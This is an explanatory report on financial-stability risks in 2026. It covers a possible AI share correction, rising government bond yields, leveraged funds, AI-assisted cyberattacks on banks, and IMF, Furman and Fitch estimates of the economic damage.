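Denmark has a similar problem in its mortgage market. On 1 December the country's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, published its half-yearly assessment, *Globale risici understreger behovet for at fastholde robustheden i den finansielle sektor* (2026), which named extensive exposure to AI and rising government debt in large economies as significant risks. The bank expected technology companies' borrowing to keep rising into 2027 and, like the ECB, thought that their bond sales tie the share and debt markets more closely together.

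The bank found Danish banks well prepared. In its stress test, every systemic bank (one whose failure could endanger the whole financial system) had enough liquidity to last at least four months in a severe scenario without raising money in the markets. This test is more relevant to a sudden shock at funds than DNB's capital test, because it measures whether banks can keep making payments when their usual lenders stop lending. The liquidity would also help banks meet their customers' need for cash.

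Danish non-banks are more vulnerable. Danish home loans are mostly financed with mortgage bonds. A few highly leveraged funds hold similar positions in this market, financed with short-term repo loans. If their lenders demanded more collateral, the funds might all sell mortgage bonds at once. Pension companies and other investment funds also depend on the repo market, where banks pass cash between investors. The leveraged funds operate across Scandinavia, so trouble in one country could spread to its neighbours.

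The Danish bank did not link these funds' positions to AI shares. An AI correction would affect them only if it made their lenders nervous, lowered the price of their bonds or caused them losses elsewhere. But the bank's warning is easier to check than a general one about hidden links, because the bank identified the type of fund, the market and the source of the short-term money. If the funds borrowed less or for longer, they would have more time to raise cash before having to sell.

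## How rising government bond yields make a correction worse

The IMF, DNB and the Parliament briefing all discuss government debt alongside AI because a rise in bond yields could both trigger an AI correction and make it harder to deal with.

### Why yields rose in 2026

A government bond pays fixed sums, which are worth less to investors if they expect higher inflation or can earn more elsewhere. The bond's price then falls until its yield is high enough to attract buyers.

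Inflation rose in 2026 because war in the Middle East disrupted energy supplies, as the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026) described. Central banks responded by raising interest rates. In November, inflation was 3.2% in France and 4.1% in Spain, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026). Both rates had fallen since October but were still well above the ECB's 2% target. Investors saw a 94% chance of another ECB rate increase on 17 December.

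Doubts about government budgets also pushed up bond yields. Reuters' *Bond markets from U.S. to Japan whacked* (2026) reported that on 18 August, long-term borrowing costs in the United States, Japan and Germany reached their highest levels in decades because of worries about inflation and public finances. Two weeks later, yields were at such highs again. *Global bond yields hit highest levels in decades* (Chivers, 2026) linked this to renewed conflict in the Gulf, which had raised oil prices, and to signs from the Federal Reserve's chair that interest rates might rise.

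The effects of government budgets and inflation on bond yields are hard to separate. In *Global Bond Markets Catch on Fire*, the economist Brooks (2026) tried to do so using the ten-year yield that current bond prices imply for ten years from now. An oil shock in 2026 should barely affect this yield, whereas doubts about whether a government can manage its debt should raise it. Over ten days in August, it rose most in Japan, followed by the UK, France and Italy, all of which have large public debts. This is reasonable evidence that budgets matter, although ten days is a short period and Brooks also thought rising American yields were raising yields elsewhere.

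The buyers of government bonds have changed too. Central banks bought huge amounts of them during the pandemic to support the economy and cared little about the return. They are now reducing their holdings, so governments rely more on investors who buy only if the yield is attractive. Vamvakidis and Wu expect this to make yields more volatile.

### How high yields are

The table shows ten-year yields in three large economies. Those for 27 November come from Morningstar, and the other figures are approximate.

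| | End of 2025 | 27 November 2026 | High in mid-2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 4.92% | 5.3% |
| United Kingdom | 4.5% | 5.20% | 5.5% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 3.28% | 4.7% |

According to Gore-Langton, DNB said that interest rates around the world had reached their highest level since 2000. That does not match the ten-year yields in the table, which are all lower than in 2007. They had fallen somewhat since mid-November, but Germany's would have had to be 1.4 percentage points higher to pass its 2007 level. DNB's statement fits some longer-term bonds better. In 2025, for example, Britain's 30-year yield was already at its highest since 1998.

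According to Xinhua, the ECB said longer-term yields are at their highest in two decades. That is roughly right for the United States, where the 30-year yield passed 5.3% in August, the highest since 2007, according to the World Economic Forum's *Bond sell-off* (2026). For much of Europe, 15 years is probably more accurate than two decades, based on the headline of Euronews' *European government bond yields surge to 15-year highs as sell-off deepens* (2026).

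The financial system coped with yields of 4% or 5% before the 2008 crisis, when they were normal, but governments owe far more now. The US government owed investors about 35% of GDP in 2007 and owes about 100% today. If it paid 5% on all of that debt, interest would cost 5% of GDP a year, compared with less than 2% in 2007.

### Lower prices for AI shares

Discount rates tend to rise with bond yields, which lowers share prices. In the earlier pricing example, the share is worth about €33 at a discount rate of 8% and expected growth of 5%. If the discount rate rises to 9%, the share's value falls by a quarter to €25. If investors also lower their growth forecast to 4%, it falls to €20, 40% below the original €33.

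The effect on share prices depends on why yields are rising. If investors expect the economy to grow faster, they may raise their profit forecasts too, and share prices need not fall. The same is true if inflation increases a company's profits as much as it increases yields. AI shares are in more danger if yields rise because investors distrust government budgets or because central banks are raising rates to slow the economy, since neither increases AI companies' profits.

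The American ten-year yield rose by about three-quarters of a percentage point between the end of 2025 and late November 2026. That rise alone would lower the share price in the example by a fifth. Yet the Nasdaq-100 was higher on 19 November than at the start of the year, even after its autumn losses. Investors must have become more optimistic about profits or accepted a smaller reward for risk. Strong earnings justify some of this optimism, but prices now depend on it more than they did a year ago.

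Higher yields also directly raise AI companies' borrowing costs. Lenders charge companies more than they could earn from government bonds, so a rise of one percentage point in yields adds about $1 billion a year to the interest on $100 billion of new borrowing. Existing fixed-rate bonds are not affected until the company has to replace them.

### Losses on safe assets

When yields rise, the government bonds that are supposed to be the safe part of an investor's portfolio lose value, and they lose more the longer they have left to run. If yields rise from 3% to 4%, the price of a bond that pays 3% a year falls by about 2% with two years left, 8% with ten years left and 17% with 30 years left.

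A bank that keeps a bond until it matures still gets all its money back, and accounting rules often let it ignore the fall in price until then. The loss becomes real if depositors withdraw their money and the bank has to sell the bond. In March 2023, the American lender Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling $21 billion of bonds. Its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, and the bank failed.

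The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025) warned that a sharp rise in yields could strain banks' balance sheets and endanger open-ended funds, whose investors can withdraw money after a loss. In April 2026, the IMF added that turbulent bond markets could revive the "sovereign–bank nexus", the dependence of banks and governments on each other. Banks own many of their own government's bonds, so doubts about the government weaken the banks. If the government then has to rescue them, it borrows more, which increases the doubts. Ireland's public debt rose from about 24% of GDP in 2007 to about 120% in 2012, partly because the government borrowed to rescue its banks.

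Pension funds and insurers are in a different position because higher yields also reduce the present value of what they owe. A Dutch pension fund can lose money on its bonds and still be better able to pay future pensions. The ECB found in November that euro area insurers and pension funds were coping with the rise in yields.

Rising yields can leave pension funds short of cash. Many use derivatives to protect themselves against falling yields, and have to hand over cash or collateral when yields rise. In September 2022, a British government budget with large unfunded tax cuts caused long-term yields to jump. Pension funds sold government bonds to meet demands for cash, which pushed yields higher and led to more demands. The Bank of England stopped this cycle by buying about £19 billion of bonds. Vamvakidis and Wu warned that pension funds and insurers have since moved more money into derivatives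 and assets that are hard to sell, and rely more on the same asset managers, so many could have to sell at the same time.

A fall in bond prices could also push down AI shares without any news about AI. With a 5% haircut, a fund can borrow €95 million against bonds worth €100 million. If the bonds fall to €92 million, it can borrow only €87.4 million and has to find €7.6 million. It might well sell some AI shares to raise the money, because they are easy to sell and have made large gains.

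### Hedge fund trades in government bonds

Some hedge funds make trades in government bonds that earn very little per bond, so they borrow heavily to make the trades worthwhile. The best known, the basis trade, exploits a small gap between the price of a bond and the price of a futures contract, an agreement to deliver the bond at a fixed price on a later date. Futures are often slightly overpriced because many asset managers prefer them to bonds, which take more cash to buy.

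For example, a hedge fund buys $100 million of bonds with $2 million of its own money and $98 million borrowed in the repo market. It sells futures on the same bonds at a price that will give it a $50,000 profit after three months' interest on the loan. That profit is 0.05% of the bonds' value but 2.5% of the fund's own money, or about 10% a year.

A change in yields does little direct harm to this trade, because a loss on the bonds comes with a similar gain on the futures. The danger is in the funding. If lenders raise the haircut from 2% to 4%, the fund has to double its own money to $4 million or sell half of its bonds. A sudden fall in yields can also cause trouble, because the fund has to pay its losses on the futures in cash every day but doesn't receive the gain on the bonds until it sells them.

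Hedge funds faced both problems in March 2020. As the pandemic spread, many kinds of investors sold US government bonds to raise cash, and hedge funds cut their basis trades. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of government bonds in about a month to calm the market. Economists disagree about how much of the turmoil hedge funds caused, because foreign central banks and ordinary bond funds also sold heavily.

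Other trades are riskier because nothing offsets the loss. A fund might borrow to buy Italian bonds, hoping that their yields will fall towards Germany's. If Italy's yields rise instead, the fund loses money at once and may have to sell, which raises Italy's yields further. In his foreword to the ECB's November review, Vujčić pointed to the growing presence of "news-sensitive, leveraged investors" in sovereign bond markets. The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) warned that high public debt makes bond markets more fragile when hedge funds have to sell.

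In 2026, hedge funds reduced some of their repo borrowing without causing wider instability, and bond markets absorbed the year's pressures without serious disruption, according to Hedgeweek's *IMF warns of AI correction and rising bond yields*. Hedge funds are also useful buyers of bonds while central banks are withdrawing from the market. But this reduction was orderly and took place while share prices were fairly strong. A rushed one after large losses on AI shares would be more likely to disrupt markets.

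### Governments with less room for a rescue

Higher yields raise a government's interest costs only as its old debt matures and is refinanced, which is why the Parliament briefing singled out countries that have shortened the average life of their debt.

Two hypothetical countries each owe €1 trillion. One borrows for ten years at a time and replaces a tenth of its debt every year, while the other borrows for five years and replaces a fifth. If yields rise by two percentage points and stay there, both will eventually pay €20 billion more a year. After three years, the first country is paying an extra €6 billion a year and the second €12 billion. The second also has to find buyers for €200 billion of bonds every year, even in a very bad year.

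Governments have sensible reasons to borrow for shorter periods. Short-term debt is usually cheaper, and a government that expects yields to fall would rather not commit to today's rates for 30 years. The buybacks that the US Treasury expanded in August helped to lower long-term yields, but if the Treasury pays for them with short-term debt, it has to refinance more often. The briefing also noted, as Προκοπίου reported, that more government bond investors now react quickly to changes, which makes frequent refinancing riskier.

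Governments and the ECB could have less room to respond to a crisis than they had in the pandemic. In 2020, Germany could borrow for ten years at about −0.5%, so investors were in effect paying to lend to it. At the yield of late November 2026, an extra €100 billion of German debt would cost about €3.3 billion a year. Euro area inflation was also close to zero in 2020, which left the ECB free to buy bonds on a vast scale. Such purchases would be much harder to justify with inflation at 3% or 4%.

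DNB's *Hoge overheidsschulden bemoeilijken inflatiebestrijding* (2026) warned on 3 December that high government debt can also make the ECB's task harder. Each interest rate increase raises governments' costs, so a central bank fighting inflation may push the weakest governments into financial trouble. Since 2022, the ECB has had a programme for buying the bonds of a country whose yields rise without good reason, but the ECB considers whether the country follows the EU's budget rules.

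Fiscal space varies widely within Europe. Dutch public debt is below 50% of GDP, while France's is above 110%. In late November, strategists at the bank ING thought the rating agency S&P might have enough reason to lower its outlook for France, Morningstar reported. DNB's concern about fiscal space therefore applies more to Europe as a whole than to the Netherlands.

An AI correction might not require a large rescue. Governments did not have to save the financial system after the dot-com crash, and they do not owe shareholders compensation for their losses. Governments' limited room to spend or cut taxes would matter mostly if the losses spread to banks or caused high unemployment. A deep slump would also reduce inflation, which would give central banks more freedom to cut rates than they have now.

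### Whether investors would move into bonds

Falling share prices can also lower bond yields, because frightened investors often sell shares and buy government bonds. After the dot-com crash, the American ten-year yield fell from more than 6% in 2000 to less than 4% in late 2002. Lower yields help by reducing discount rates, raising the value of bonds that banks and funds own, and making government borrowing cheaper.

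In November 2026, strategists at the Swedish bank SEB said the equity sell-off had helped drive a rally in bonds since the middle of the month, according to Morningstar. They also cited lower inflation expectations and a fear that central banks would raise rates too far, so it is unclear how much of the rally came from investors leaving the stock market. The rally was modest, and the American yield was still 4.92%.

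Between February and mid-April 2026, world share prices fell by 8% while government bond yields rose sharply, according to Reuters' *IMF warns Middle East war driving up financial stability risks* (2026). Tobias Adrian explained in the IMF's *3Q Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) that higher energy prices and fear of inflation had pushed yields up and weighed on riskier assets. American shares and government bonds also fell together for several days in April 2025, after President Trump announced high tariffs.

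Whether bonds soften a fall in share prices seems to depend mostly on what caused it. Inflation and doubts about public finances are bad for both shares and bonds. Disappointment about AI should be better for bonds, because it points to slower growth, lower inflation and lower interest rates. If an AI correction began with weak earnings, lower bond yields would probably bring some relief, at least at first. That relief might be smaller than in 2000, when the US government had a budget surplus. It now has a deficit of about 6% of GDP, and a stock market crash would increase it by reducing tax revenue.

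In the pricing example, if expected growth falls from 5% to 4% and the discount rate falls from 8% to 7.5%, the share price drops from €33 to about €29, a loss of 14%. If the discount rate instead rises to 9%, the same fall in expected growth lowers the price to €20.

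## How AI-assisted cyberattacks could add a second shock

A bank can have plenty of capital and still be unable to pay anyone if its computers stop working. A cyberattack therefore threatens financial stability in a different way from a fall in share prices or a rise in bond yields. It can do damage without destroying any wealth, by stopping payments that other firms are waiting for.

### How an outage spreads

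Banks pay one another huge sums every day and fund much of this with the payments they receive. Suppose a large bank normally receives €10 billion a day from other banks and sends them the same amount. If an attack disables its system for sending payments but money keeps arriving, by evening the bank holds €10 billion that the others had expected to get back. A smaller bank that was counting on €500 million of it has to borrow or delay its own payments, and a delay leaves the next bank short. Banks can therefore run short of cash even when none of them has made a bad investment.

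Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee estimated how far such a shortage could spread in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2022). If any one of the five most active American banks could not send payments, the effects would reach 38% of the payment network on average. This estimate assumes that other banks keep paying the affected bank. In practice they would probably notice and stop, which would protect them but deprive the affected bank of incoming payments.

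A central bank can lend to banks that are short of money, as in any other panic, but a loan does not repair damaged records. A bank that is unsure how much each customer has in their account may have to stay closed until it has checked.

Customers who cannot log in don't know whether their bank has a technical fault or something worse. Some may move their money as soon as the service returns, and customers of similar banks may move theirs before any outage. In July 2026 the ESRB described several ways this could happen, according to Cyprus Mail's *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026). They include a gradual loss of confidence in smaller institutions and coordinated attacks on payment and settlement systems (settlement is the final exchange of securities for money). Misinformation could make an attack worse, because a rumour that a bank has lost its customers' savings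 is easier to believe while its app is down.

These scenarios are hypothetical, and actual cyberattacks have so far done less harm. The IMF's April 2024 stability report found that smaller American banks had lost a modest amount of deposits after cyberattacks, but found no major run. It also estimated that the most extreme losses a firm could expect from a cyber incident had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. A loss of that size would cause many small banks to fail and would hurt even a large one. The IMF's concern in October 2026 that an attack could spread from one firm to others is therefore based mostly on how the financial system is connected, with few past cases to support it.

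### Suppliers that many firms share

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American company that sells software to protect computers from hackers, sent its customers a faulty update. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, including machines at banks, airlines and hospitals. No attacker was involved, and most of the large firms recovered within days. But thousands of organisations had trouble on the same morning because they had bought protection from the same supplier.

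DNB warned in November that financial institutions depend on only a few cybersecurity companies for protection, Gore-Langton reported. In his foreword to the ECB's review, Vujčić also pointed to "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". The Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Working together against new AI enhanced cyber threats* said that if many financial firms use the same AI models, cloud services and technology suppliers, they may share the same weaknesses, and a single attack could at worst spread through payment or securities systems.

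Each bank can still have good reasons to choose the popular supplier, even if that makes it more likely that all the banks fail together. Suppose 20 banks each run their own security, and each has a 1% chance of a serious security failure in a given year. On average, one of them fails every five years, and the chance of all 20 failing together is practically zero. If they all move to a shared supplier that is five times as reliable, each bank's risk drops to 0.2%. But a failure at the supplier now hits all 20 banks at once, so the chance of a complete shutdown rises from practically zero to 0.2%.

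Payment processing is also concentrated. In 2025 Klaas Knot, then DNB's president, said that two American companies control more than 60% of Europe's payment processing, NL Times reported. He was mainly worried about Europe's dependence on foreign firms, which could be a problem even if nobody hacked them.

Banks share encryption methods even more widely than they share suppliers, as most rely on the same few public standards. Encryption keeps payment orders secret and helps prove who sent them. In early December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that organisations need to improve their security quickly because AI is advancing so fast that protected information could become readable. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft supported the warning, according to EenVandaag's *Digitale beveiliging veroudert snel, hoe zorgelijk is deze ontwikkeling?* (2026). Marco Doeland, head of security at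 the Dutch banks' association (NVB), called the warning serious but no reason yet for panic.

The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) that American officials likewise saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But replacing encryption across a bank takes years, so banks have to start well before anyone can break the old methods. The Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) had already concluded in the spring that advances in AI and quantum computing could require at least a partial rethink of existing security strategies.

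### DNB's warning of an outage lasting days

When DNB published its warning on 24 November, Sleijpen said society should prepare for a financial-sector outage lasting several days, because AI has increased the cyber threat. This means being able to manage for three days without a bank card, according to DutchReview's *Hackers could take Dutch banks offline for days, warns DNB* (2026). Sleijpen also said hackers' attacks are becoming faster and more powerful as AI spreads, according to a report carried by Drimble, *Sleijpen waarschuwt voor mogelijk dagenlange verstoring banken* (2026).

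According to NPO Radio 1's *Zijn Nederlandse banken goed genoeg beveiligd tegen cyberaanvallen?* (2026), DNB also said that a bank will be hacked at some point. Criminals attack banks constantly, so a break-in somewhere is close to certain, but most break-ins do not stop payments. An outage of several days across the sector would be much rarer, and DNB's advice to prepare for one is not a forecast that it will happen soon.

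The NVB largely agreed with DNB. According to Nieuws.nl's *Banken raden voorzorgsmaatregelen aan na cyberwaarschuwing DNB* (2026), it said that Dutch payments are very reliable but that customers would do well to prepare for a disruption, and it repeated its advice to keep some cash in reserve. It added that banks often rehearse outages and treat the threat as a top priority at the highest level. Banks have an interest in sounding reliable, so their advice to keep cash is fairly good evidence that they take the risk seriously.

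In 2025, a Dutch payments forum chaired by DNB suggested keeping €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child, enough for about 72 hours. If every Dutch household withdrew that much, the total would be a little over €1 billion. That is well under 1% of household deposits, so people can follow the advice without weakening their banks. The cash would also reduce the pressure on banks during an outage, since customers who can buy food are more likely to wait calmly for repairs. But people could only spend it in shops that accept cash and whose tills still work.

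Tom Dechaene, who supervised Belgium's banks until he retired from the National Bank of Belgium on 30 November, said it was "only a matter of time" before a cyberattack takes a European bank offline for a few days or longer, according to The Brussels Times' *Keep cash at home in case of cyberattacks* (2026). He thought banks probably spend more on protection than any other sector outside defence. He also thought their security had improved greatly over the past five years, but that hackers had improved too.

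### Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026), a special feature in the ECB's November review, examines this question. AI could give attackers an advantage by making attacks cheaper and faster while making protection more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Even banks with strong security are at risk because they depend on outside providers and have unequal access to the most advanced models.

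The argument about cost is convincing in the short term. An attacker needs only one weakness that a bank has overlooked, while the bank has to look after thousands of programs, many of them old. If AI halves the cost of an attempt, a criminal with the same budget can make twice as many. The bank has to deal with all of them and still protect all its systems.

When somebody discovers a flaw in widely used software, defenders need time for the supplier to write a fix and for customers to install it, ideally before criminals work out how to exploit the flaw. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) describes a "collapse of defensive time buffers" as one effect of the most capable AI models. Banks cannot simply install every fix immediately, because a faulty one can crash a payment system, just as a faulty CrowdStrike update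 crashed computers around the world. AI therefore forces banks to choose more often between rushing an update and leaving a system exposed.

The ESRB issued a formal warning in July, calling these developments a source of systemic risk to the EU and saying that payment and settlement systems must remain protected, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). At the same time, the ECB wrote to the heads of the largest euro area banks and asked for defence plans by 31 October. The ECB wrote that recent developments had "potentially profound implications" for banks' systems, according to FStech's *ECB orders banks to prepare AI cyber defence plans*.

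In July, euro-area banks did not have access to some versions of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026). Anthropic restricts the model because of what it can do, which keeps it from criminals as well as from banks' security teams. Access may have widened since then, because cybersecurity organisations can apply to use the latest version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

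AI might favour defenders in the longer term. A bank can run a model on its own code, which outsiders usually cannot see, and repair flaws before anyone else finds them. The danger is greatest over the next few years, while old software still contains many flaws and criminals already have capable tools.

There is good evidence that attacks increased in autumn 2026. On the day of DNB's warning, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer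 than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times as many per day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but some of the increase could come from firms reporting breaches more often.

Neither set of figures is specific to finance. ECB Banking Supervision (2025) said that the number of attacks reported by banks had risen sharply. That was a year before the autumn increase, so AI agents are unlikely to be the only cause.

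The British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This is reassuring about large banks, which mostly follow good practice and have supervisors who check, but less so about their smaller suppliers. A bank with excellent security can still lose a service for days if an attacker gets into a poorly protected supplier. Good practice would also not have stopped every attack, and a financial system with a few critical suppliers could suffer badly from a single successful one.

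### Whether the shocks would come together

Sleijpen mainly argued in November that the danger lies in several shocks arriving together. The ECB speech *Where AI risks meet* (1 October 2026) has a similar idea in its title. A cyberattack and an AI correction could coincide by chance, because something else causes both, or because one sets off the other. How seriously to take DNB's warning depends a good deal on which of these is most likely.

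The chance that a serious bank outage coincides with a market crash by accident depends on how long markets stay weak. Suppose a country has such an outage once every ten years on average, for reasons unrelated to share prices. The chance of one in the worst month of a crash is about 0.8%. American share prices fell for about two and a half years after the dot-com peak, and the chance of at least one outage in that time is about 22%. If AI made outages four times as frequent, these chances would rise to about 3% and 63%. The rates are invented, but more frequent attacks would make an overlap more likely even if they had no connection to AI shares. In a long slump, however, the outage would probably miss the few weeks when funds most urgently need cash.

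AI can amplify the risks of both a market correction and a cyberattack without making them happen at the same time. *Nationalbanken i ny analyse* (Brahm, 2026) reports that Denmark's central bank concluded that AI amplifies both cyber risks and other vulnerabilities in the financial sector. But the most likely trigger for a correction is disappointment with AI, while the cyber threat grows when AI improves quickly. If progress stalled, AI shares would fall, but attackers' tools would also stop getting better. Slok said at the ECB's annual forum that AI will affect financial stability whether it delivers more or less than people expect, according to Cyber Daily's *AI could disrupt the economy, regardless of whether it booms or crashes* (2026). That supports two separate worries about AI, because it cannot exceed expectations and fall short of them at the same time.

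Cheap, capable models are an important exception because they both threaten the leading developers' profits and help attackers. If a company released a free, downloadable model nearly as good as the best ones, AI shares could fall within days and criminals would have a better tool within weeks. None of the central banks has published an estimate of how likely this is, but DeepSeek's release in January 2025 did briefly push down AI shares.

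Geopolitical conflict is a stronger reason to expect shocks to coincide than anything specific to AI, and it is the cause with the clearest support in official statements. In May DNB wrote that the risks it identifies "are not isolated phenomena" and that geopolitical tensions make several of them worse, including cyberattacks, government debt and possible losses in highly valued markets. The war in the Middle East has already pushed up bond yields, which weigh on AI shares, and a war also gives hostile governments a reason to attack foreign banks.

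A cyberattack could also directly lower AI share prices. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run much of the cloud computing that banks use, and they make up a large part of the main share indices. A long outage at one of them could stop payments and frighten its shareholders on the same day. Past outages suggest that it would take a much bigger shock than any so far to make investors sell. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud service disrupted websites, apps and several British banks for much of a day, but Amazon's share price rose. That fault was accidental and engineers fixed it within hours. Investors might respond differently to an attack that exposed customers' data or lasted a week.

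An attack is more likely to worsen a fall that has already begun. The fund that had to find €7.6 million after its bonds lost value might have the money but be unable to deliver it because its bank cannot send payments. In a calm market the lender would probably wait a day or two. In a falling market the collateral loses value every hour, so the lender may treat the delay as a default and sell the bonds, even though the fund is solvent. Three days without payments would be a nuisance for a household with €70 in cash, but many funds have to meet a margin call by the next day.

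Something similar happened on a small scale in November 2023, when criminals attacked the American brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank. The firm could not settle US government bond trades normally and temporarily owed $9 billion to BNY, the bank that handles much of that market. ICBC put more money into the firm and the market kept working. But the US was not in a financial crisis, and the firm had a rich parent. If several brokers had been in difficulty and lenders were already nervous, $9 billion of unsettled debt would have been harder to contain.

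A market correction could in turn attract attacks. A government that wants to do as much damage as possible has a reason to wait until markets are weak. Most criminals want a ransom and have little reason to follow share prices. The ESRB's scenarios include state-backed operations, but none of the official statements gives an example of an attacker timing an attack on a bank to coincide with a market fall.

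## How much harm a correction could do, and how earlier warnings fared

An AI correction could leave the world economy about 1.1% smaller in 2028 than it would otherwise be, according to a scenario that IMF staff published in October 2026. That is about $1.3 trillion in annual output, in a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. Other forecasters have projected both milder and much more severe effects.

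### The IMF's scenario

In one of the three AI scenarios in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), AI does not raise productivity as fast as investors hoped, so they lower their forecasts of technology companies' profits. American shares fall by 20%, and credit becomes considerably harder to get. By 2028, US output is 1.8% below the IMF's main forecast, and the Asian economies at the centre of the AI supply chain lose 1.7%. Deniz Igan, who leads the IMF's research on the world economy, discussed the scenario in an interview with the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经.

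This would be a serious slowdown but not a collapse. The baseline puts world growth at 3.4% in 2027, according to Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). If the whole 1.1% loss came in that one year, the world economy would still grow by about 2.3%. In 2009, after the financial crisis, it did not grow at all. But the baseline already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, so the 1.1% loss would come on top of some slowdown.

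Asia would suffer almost as much as the United States because it makes most of the hardware. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. Exporters that have grown this fast on AI orders could lose a lot if the orders stop. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reported that AI investment was offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East. A correction would remove that support while oil was still expensive.

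If AI shares fell, European stock markets would probably fall less than those in Asia's advanced economies. IMF staff looked at each market's beta to AI shares, which is how much the market tends to move when those shares move 1%. If AI shares fell 20%, a market with a beta of 1.2 would typically fall 24%, and one with a beta of 0.5 would fall 10%. The staff found high betas in Asia's advanced economies and low ones in the euro area, the UK and most emerging markets, 第一财经 reported from the IMF's October press conference. But investors in low-beta markets greatly increased their holdings of American AI giants between 2022 and 2026, so they could lose money even if their home markets fell little.

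Reports of the IMF's figures differ. 凤凰网 wrote that a crash could take up to 1.3 percentage points off world growth in 2028. This is consistent with Igan's 1.1% only if output is slightly above the baseline in 2027, before the crash. 第一财经's report from the press conference gave a loss of only 0.4% of world GDP by 2028, which is too small to match either figure. It may cover a narrower shock, such as the end of the investment boom without the tighter credit. Igan's number is the safest to use because she gave it herself.

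The IMF stressed that the scenario, which is only moderately bad, is not a forecast, and it did not say how likely the scenario is. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), IMF head Georgieva described a severe scenario in which a correction cascades through indebted AI companies and "the losses could spread around the world", but she did not quantify it.

In the most optimistic of the three scenarios, AI spreads quickly and world output is 0.6% above the baseline by 2029, and eventually almost 1% above it. The modelled correction therefore lowers output by more than this scenario raises it, and does so sooner. A gain of under 1% is hard to reconcile with Georgieva's estimate that AI could add half a percentage point to growth every year for a decade, or about 5% in total. The baseline may already include much of that 5%, in which case disappointment about AI could do more lasting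 damage than the 2028 figure suggests.

### Why Furman's estimate is smaller

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) started with the growth the boom has already produced. Americans now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and their equipment. Furman counted only the spending above its 2015 to 2022 trend, and this excess reached 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026.

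Furman assumed that 75% of this extra spending goes on imports. An imported chip adds to investment, but statisticians subtract it as an import, so it adds nothing to American GDP. That leaves domestic spending of about 0.3% of GDP. He then used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the wider effects. Extra demand creates more jobs and spending, but the central bank responds with higher interest rates, which hold back housing and other investment. The net result was again about 0.3% of GDP, or about 0.6% once he added the effect of the stock market boom. He estimated that unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower than it would have been without the extra spending and the boom.

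The model works much the same way in reverse. If the data centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. The IMF expects the US economy to grow by 2.3% in 2027, so a half-point loss would leave growth at about 1.8%. Furman wrote that this would be "nothing resembling a recession", but cautioned that his results come from just one model.

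In this calculation, about one percentage point of the extra US spending of 1.3% of GDP goes on foreign equipment, or roughly $330 billion a year. Most of the direct loss from cancelled data centres would therefore fall on suppliers abroad rather than on the United States, which helps to explain why the losses the IMF estimates for Asia are so large.

The potential loss also grows as the boom continues, because more of the economy comes to depend on it. If spending on data centres keeps rising by half a percent of GDP every year, Furman estimates that building them will by itself have raised GDP by about 0.7% by the end of 2028.

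Furman's estimate is probably too low for a bad correction, because losses have larger effects than gains when companies are in debt. A data centre owner that earns 20% more than expected still pays its lenders only what it promised, but if it earns 20% less, it may default, and its lenders may then cut off other borrowers. The Federal Reserve's model covers interest rates and share prices but not runs on funds or the failure of particular lenders.

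The model also has the central bank cutting interest rates when the economy weakens. Inflation is already high and oil costs more than $100 a barrel, so rate cuts might come later and be smaller than in the model. Vamvakidis said in October that investors should not count on a rescue.

Losses on shares alone could account for a large part of the IMF's higher figure for the United States. If American households lost $10 trillion on shares and cut their spending by the 3.2 cents per dollar that Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek estimated, they would spend $320 billion less a year. That is about 1% of GDP, not counting any boost to spending from lower interest rates.

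Neither calculation includes much of the productivity that AI might add. Furman left it out because he was measuring demand. If AI tools make workers more productive, they will continue to do so after share prices fall, just as people kept using the internet after the 2000 crash.

### Fitch's harsher scenario

The rating agency Fitch published a much worse scenario in September. A sharp fall in share prices combined with a pullback in AI investment could push the US into recession and cut world growth below 1% in 2027, according to Times of Oman's *AI-driven market correction could push US into recession, global growth below 1%* (2026).

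| | What goes wrong | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | Data centre boom ends and AI share gains disappear | Growth about 0.5 points lower in the first year, 0.25 in the second | No estimate |
| IMF | US shares fall by 20% and credit tightens | GDP 1.8% below baseline by 2028 | GDP 1.1% below baseline by 2028 |
| Fitch | Sharp fall in shares and a pullback in AI investment | Recession | Growth below 1% in 2027 |

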